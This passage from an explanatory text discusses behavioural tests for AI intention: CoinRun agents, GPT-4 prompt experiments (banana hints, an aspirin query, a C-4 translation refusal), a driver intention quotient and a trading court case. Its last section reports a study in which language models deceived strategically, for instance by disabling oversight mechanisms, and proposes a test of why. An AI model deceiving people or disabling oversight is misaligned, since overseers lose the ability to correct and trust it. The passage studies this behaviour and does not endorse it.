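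This definition agrees with their definition based on beliefs and utilities if the agent is optimal in every altered environment (*robustly optimal*) and breaks ties in favour of the alternative. The proof uses the fact that guaranteeing what a policy already brings about doesn't change its value. If an optimal agent then switches, the new policy must have become at least as good, as the other definition requires. Conversely, if an alternative has become at least as good, the agent switches because of how it breaks ties.

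The observer must also use the same causal model as the agent. Otherwise, the observer may regard an event as guaranteeing an outcome when the agent does not.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, anything that adapts its behaviour can count as having intentions. For example, a thermostat that turns off the heating when another heater keeps the room warm would count as intending to warm the room. They reply that it is more appropriate to ascribe intention to a system the better one can model it as a rational agent.

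### The tests on CoinRun and GPT-4

In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to two systems. For the first, they reinterpreted published experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and normally finds a coin at the right end. An agent trained only on such levels ignored a coin that researchers put in front of it and carried on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it. They conclude that this agent intended to get the coin.

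The first result shows why one can't copy the agent's utilities from the programmers' goal, which was to collect the coin. But the experiment tests the definition only loosely, because an agent still has to take a coin placed in its path, whereas a real guarantee would give it the coin whatever it did. An agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level would also have carried on after getting the coin. Ward and colleagues say that checking every relevant set of outcomes is infeasible in practice, so they claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

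The second system was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced. Ward and colleagues added a sentence or a fact to a prompt and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed.

| Original prompt | Addition | Change in GPT-4's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | It recommends aspirin instead of telling him to call for help and not treat himself |
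| Instructions to make the user say "banana"; the user asks about breakfast | The user mentions a banana | It stops hinting at the word |
| The same instructions and question | The user mentions an apple | None: it keeps hinting at a banana |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | The user already knows how to make C-4 | It refuses to translate |

Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended the first user to seek medical help and the second to say "banana", but not "apple". In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at "monkey" and, once the user had said it, moved on to "banana". By their definition, it therefore intended the user to say "monkey" as a means to getting them to say "banana".

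The C-4 case shows how a simple reading of the definition can misidentify an intention. GPT-4 translated the instructions at first, but refused when the prompt guaranteed that the user would know how to make the explosive. The simple reading therefore implies that it had translated them so that the user would know. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text described until the extra sentence named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. Or it may have understood the text from the start, but given more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful once the prompt explicitly mentioned C-4.

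On the second explanation, they think GPT-4 may have intended to inform the user after all. Even if it did, its refusal is poor evidence of that intention. If GPT-4 was translating to be helpful, a user who already knew how to make C-4 would still want the translation. It refused because its goals had changed, and we can't tell what it was trying to achieve with its original goals by comparing its behavior under two different sets of goals.

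An extra control would help in the translation example, like the apple in the banana example, which changed the conversation without guaranteeing the result. It could be a sentence that mentions C-4 without implying that the user knows how to make it. If the model still refuses, the refusal is due to the mention of C-4 rather than to a guaranteed result.

### Whether language models have stable preferences

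The test works only if the agent has the same preferences before and after the guarantee. Ward and colleagues say GPT-4 is arguably close enough to robustly optimal, because it adapts to the content of its prompts and handles tasks as different as programming and translation. They also cite a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent that behaves nearly optimally across such changes must encode an approximately correct causal model of its environment.

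Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against carelessly applying words like "believes" and "intends" to language models. They also cite Pacchiardi and colleagues, who left intention out of their definition of lying because intention had no clear definition for such models. Ward and colleagues hope that a behavioural test answers these worries. They concede, however, that small changes in wording can affect a model's replies, and that it is unclear how far the notion of a policy applies to a language model.

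Skill at many tasks is weak evidence of stable preferences, because it shows that a model can pursue many different goals, and the prompt may determine which one it pursues. But the definition requires a model's preferences to be the same only in the two conversations being compared, not in every conversation. The banana test is strong on this point because the instructions that set the goal stayed the same throughout, while the C-4 test is weak because the added sentence may have changed the goal.

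An experimenter could measure how stable a model's preferences are in a particular case by rewording the prompt many times without changing any facts. Suppose the model recommends calling for help in 19 of 20 versions without the ambulance and in 2 of 20 with it. The guarantee then affects the recommendation much more than rewording does, which is fairly good evidence of intention. If the figures were 11 and 9, the single exchanges in the table could easily have come out the other way.

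### Scoring the intentions of a driver

The intention quotient in *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 doctoral thesis by Filip Cano Córdoba that partly reuses a 2023 conference paper, compares the probability that an agent reaches a given result with the highest and lowest probabilities that any permitted policy could achieve:

$$\text{agency} = P_{\max} - P_{\min}, \qquad \text{intention quotient} = \frac{P_{\text{agent}} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

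If an agent could make the probability of a collision anything from 0.2 to 0.6, and its policy results in a probability of 0.5, its agency is 0.4, the width of that range. Its intention quotient is 0.75, because 0.5 is three quarters of the way from 0.2 to 0.6. The method judges a sequence of events by averaging the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more agency.

The thesis tests this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing, where a parked truck blocks the view and a puddle makes the road slippery. A quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that the agency is at least 0.5. Cano Córdoba programmed one driver to hit the pedestrian if the chance arose. For this driver, the original accident gave a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, so the result was not evidence either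 way. He then generated similar scenarios by varying the puddle, the truck and the pedestrian's caution, and compared three drivers.

| Driver | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | no conclusion |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

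The scores match what Cano Córdoba built the drivers to do, which is a reasonable first check on three handmade examples. He did not test whether people would judge the drivers the same way.

The quotient does not distinguish aims from side effects. A bystander who pulls the trolley lever to save five people makes one man's death certain, when he could have made it impossible. His agency over that death and his intention quotient are both 1. A bystander who pulls the lever because he hates the man gets the same values. Scenarios without the five people would distinguish the two bystanders, because only the one who hates the man would still pull the lever, but an investigator has to think of including those scenarios.

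The method also leaves out beliefs. In an example from the thesis, a car misreads 30 km/h speed limits as 80 km/h. It shows evidence of intending to speed, although it is trying to obey the signs. Cano Córdoba defends this result by arguing that the fault is systematic and so exposes other road users to the same danger as deliberate speeding. That is a good reason to hold someone accountable for the car, but it does not show that the car intends to speed.

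### The designer's intention and the system's

Cano Córdoba suggests holding manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally rather than by accident. Courts may instead look at what the designer had in mind. Ashton describes a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, between two companies whose programs traded cryptocurrency. A fault at Quoine, which ran the exchange, left almost no orders on the market except B2C2's, and trades went through at about 250 times the usual price. B2C2's programmer had set that price nine months earlier so the program could operate safely without market data.

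Quoine argued that the trades were void because one side had made a mistake that the other knew about. The programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so the court considered the programmer's state of mind when he wrote B2C2's program. Quoine's argument failed because nobody had established that the programmer knew traders would accept such a price only by mistake, or that he had designed the program to exploit such mistakes. Ashton cites a commentator who thinks that a program that learns its own behaviour would need different treatment, perhaps as an agent acting for the programmer.

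GPT-4 in the banana test falls between these cases. The researchers supplied the goal, and the model worked out the hints, including the step through "monkey". Under the behavioural definition, we can attribute the intention to the model and still hold whoever wrote the instructions responsible for the goal.

A harmful strategy can emerge without anyone designing or asking for it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) distinguishes systems that researchers build to deceive from those that develop deception unplanned. Its main evidence for the second kind is a study by Meinke and colleagues, who found that language models from several companies deceived strategically in six test scenarios, for instance by disabling oversight mechanisms. The 2026 paper describes this deception as instrumental, meaning that it served objectives that openness would have obstructed.

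That is a claim about intention, so the test of Ward and colleagues could support or weaken it. An experimenter could guarantee to a model that nobody will interfere with its task, whether or not it is honest. If the model then stops deceiving people, it was probably deceiving them to prevent interference. If it continues, another explanation, such as a habit from training, is more likely. However, the model has to believe the guarantee, and a model that suspects a test may have little reason to trust an assurance in its prompt.
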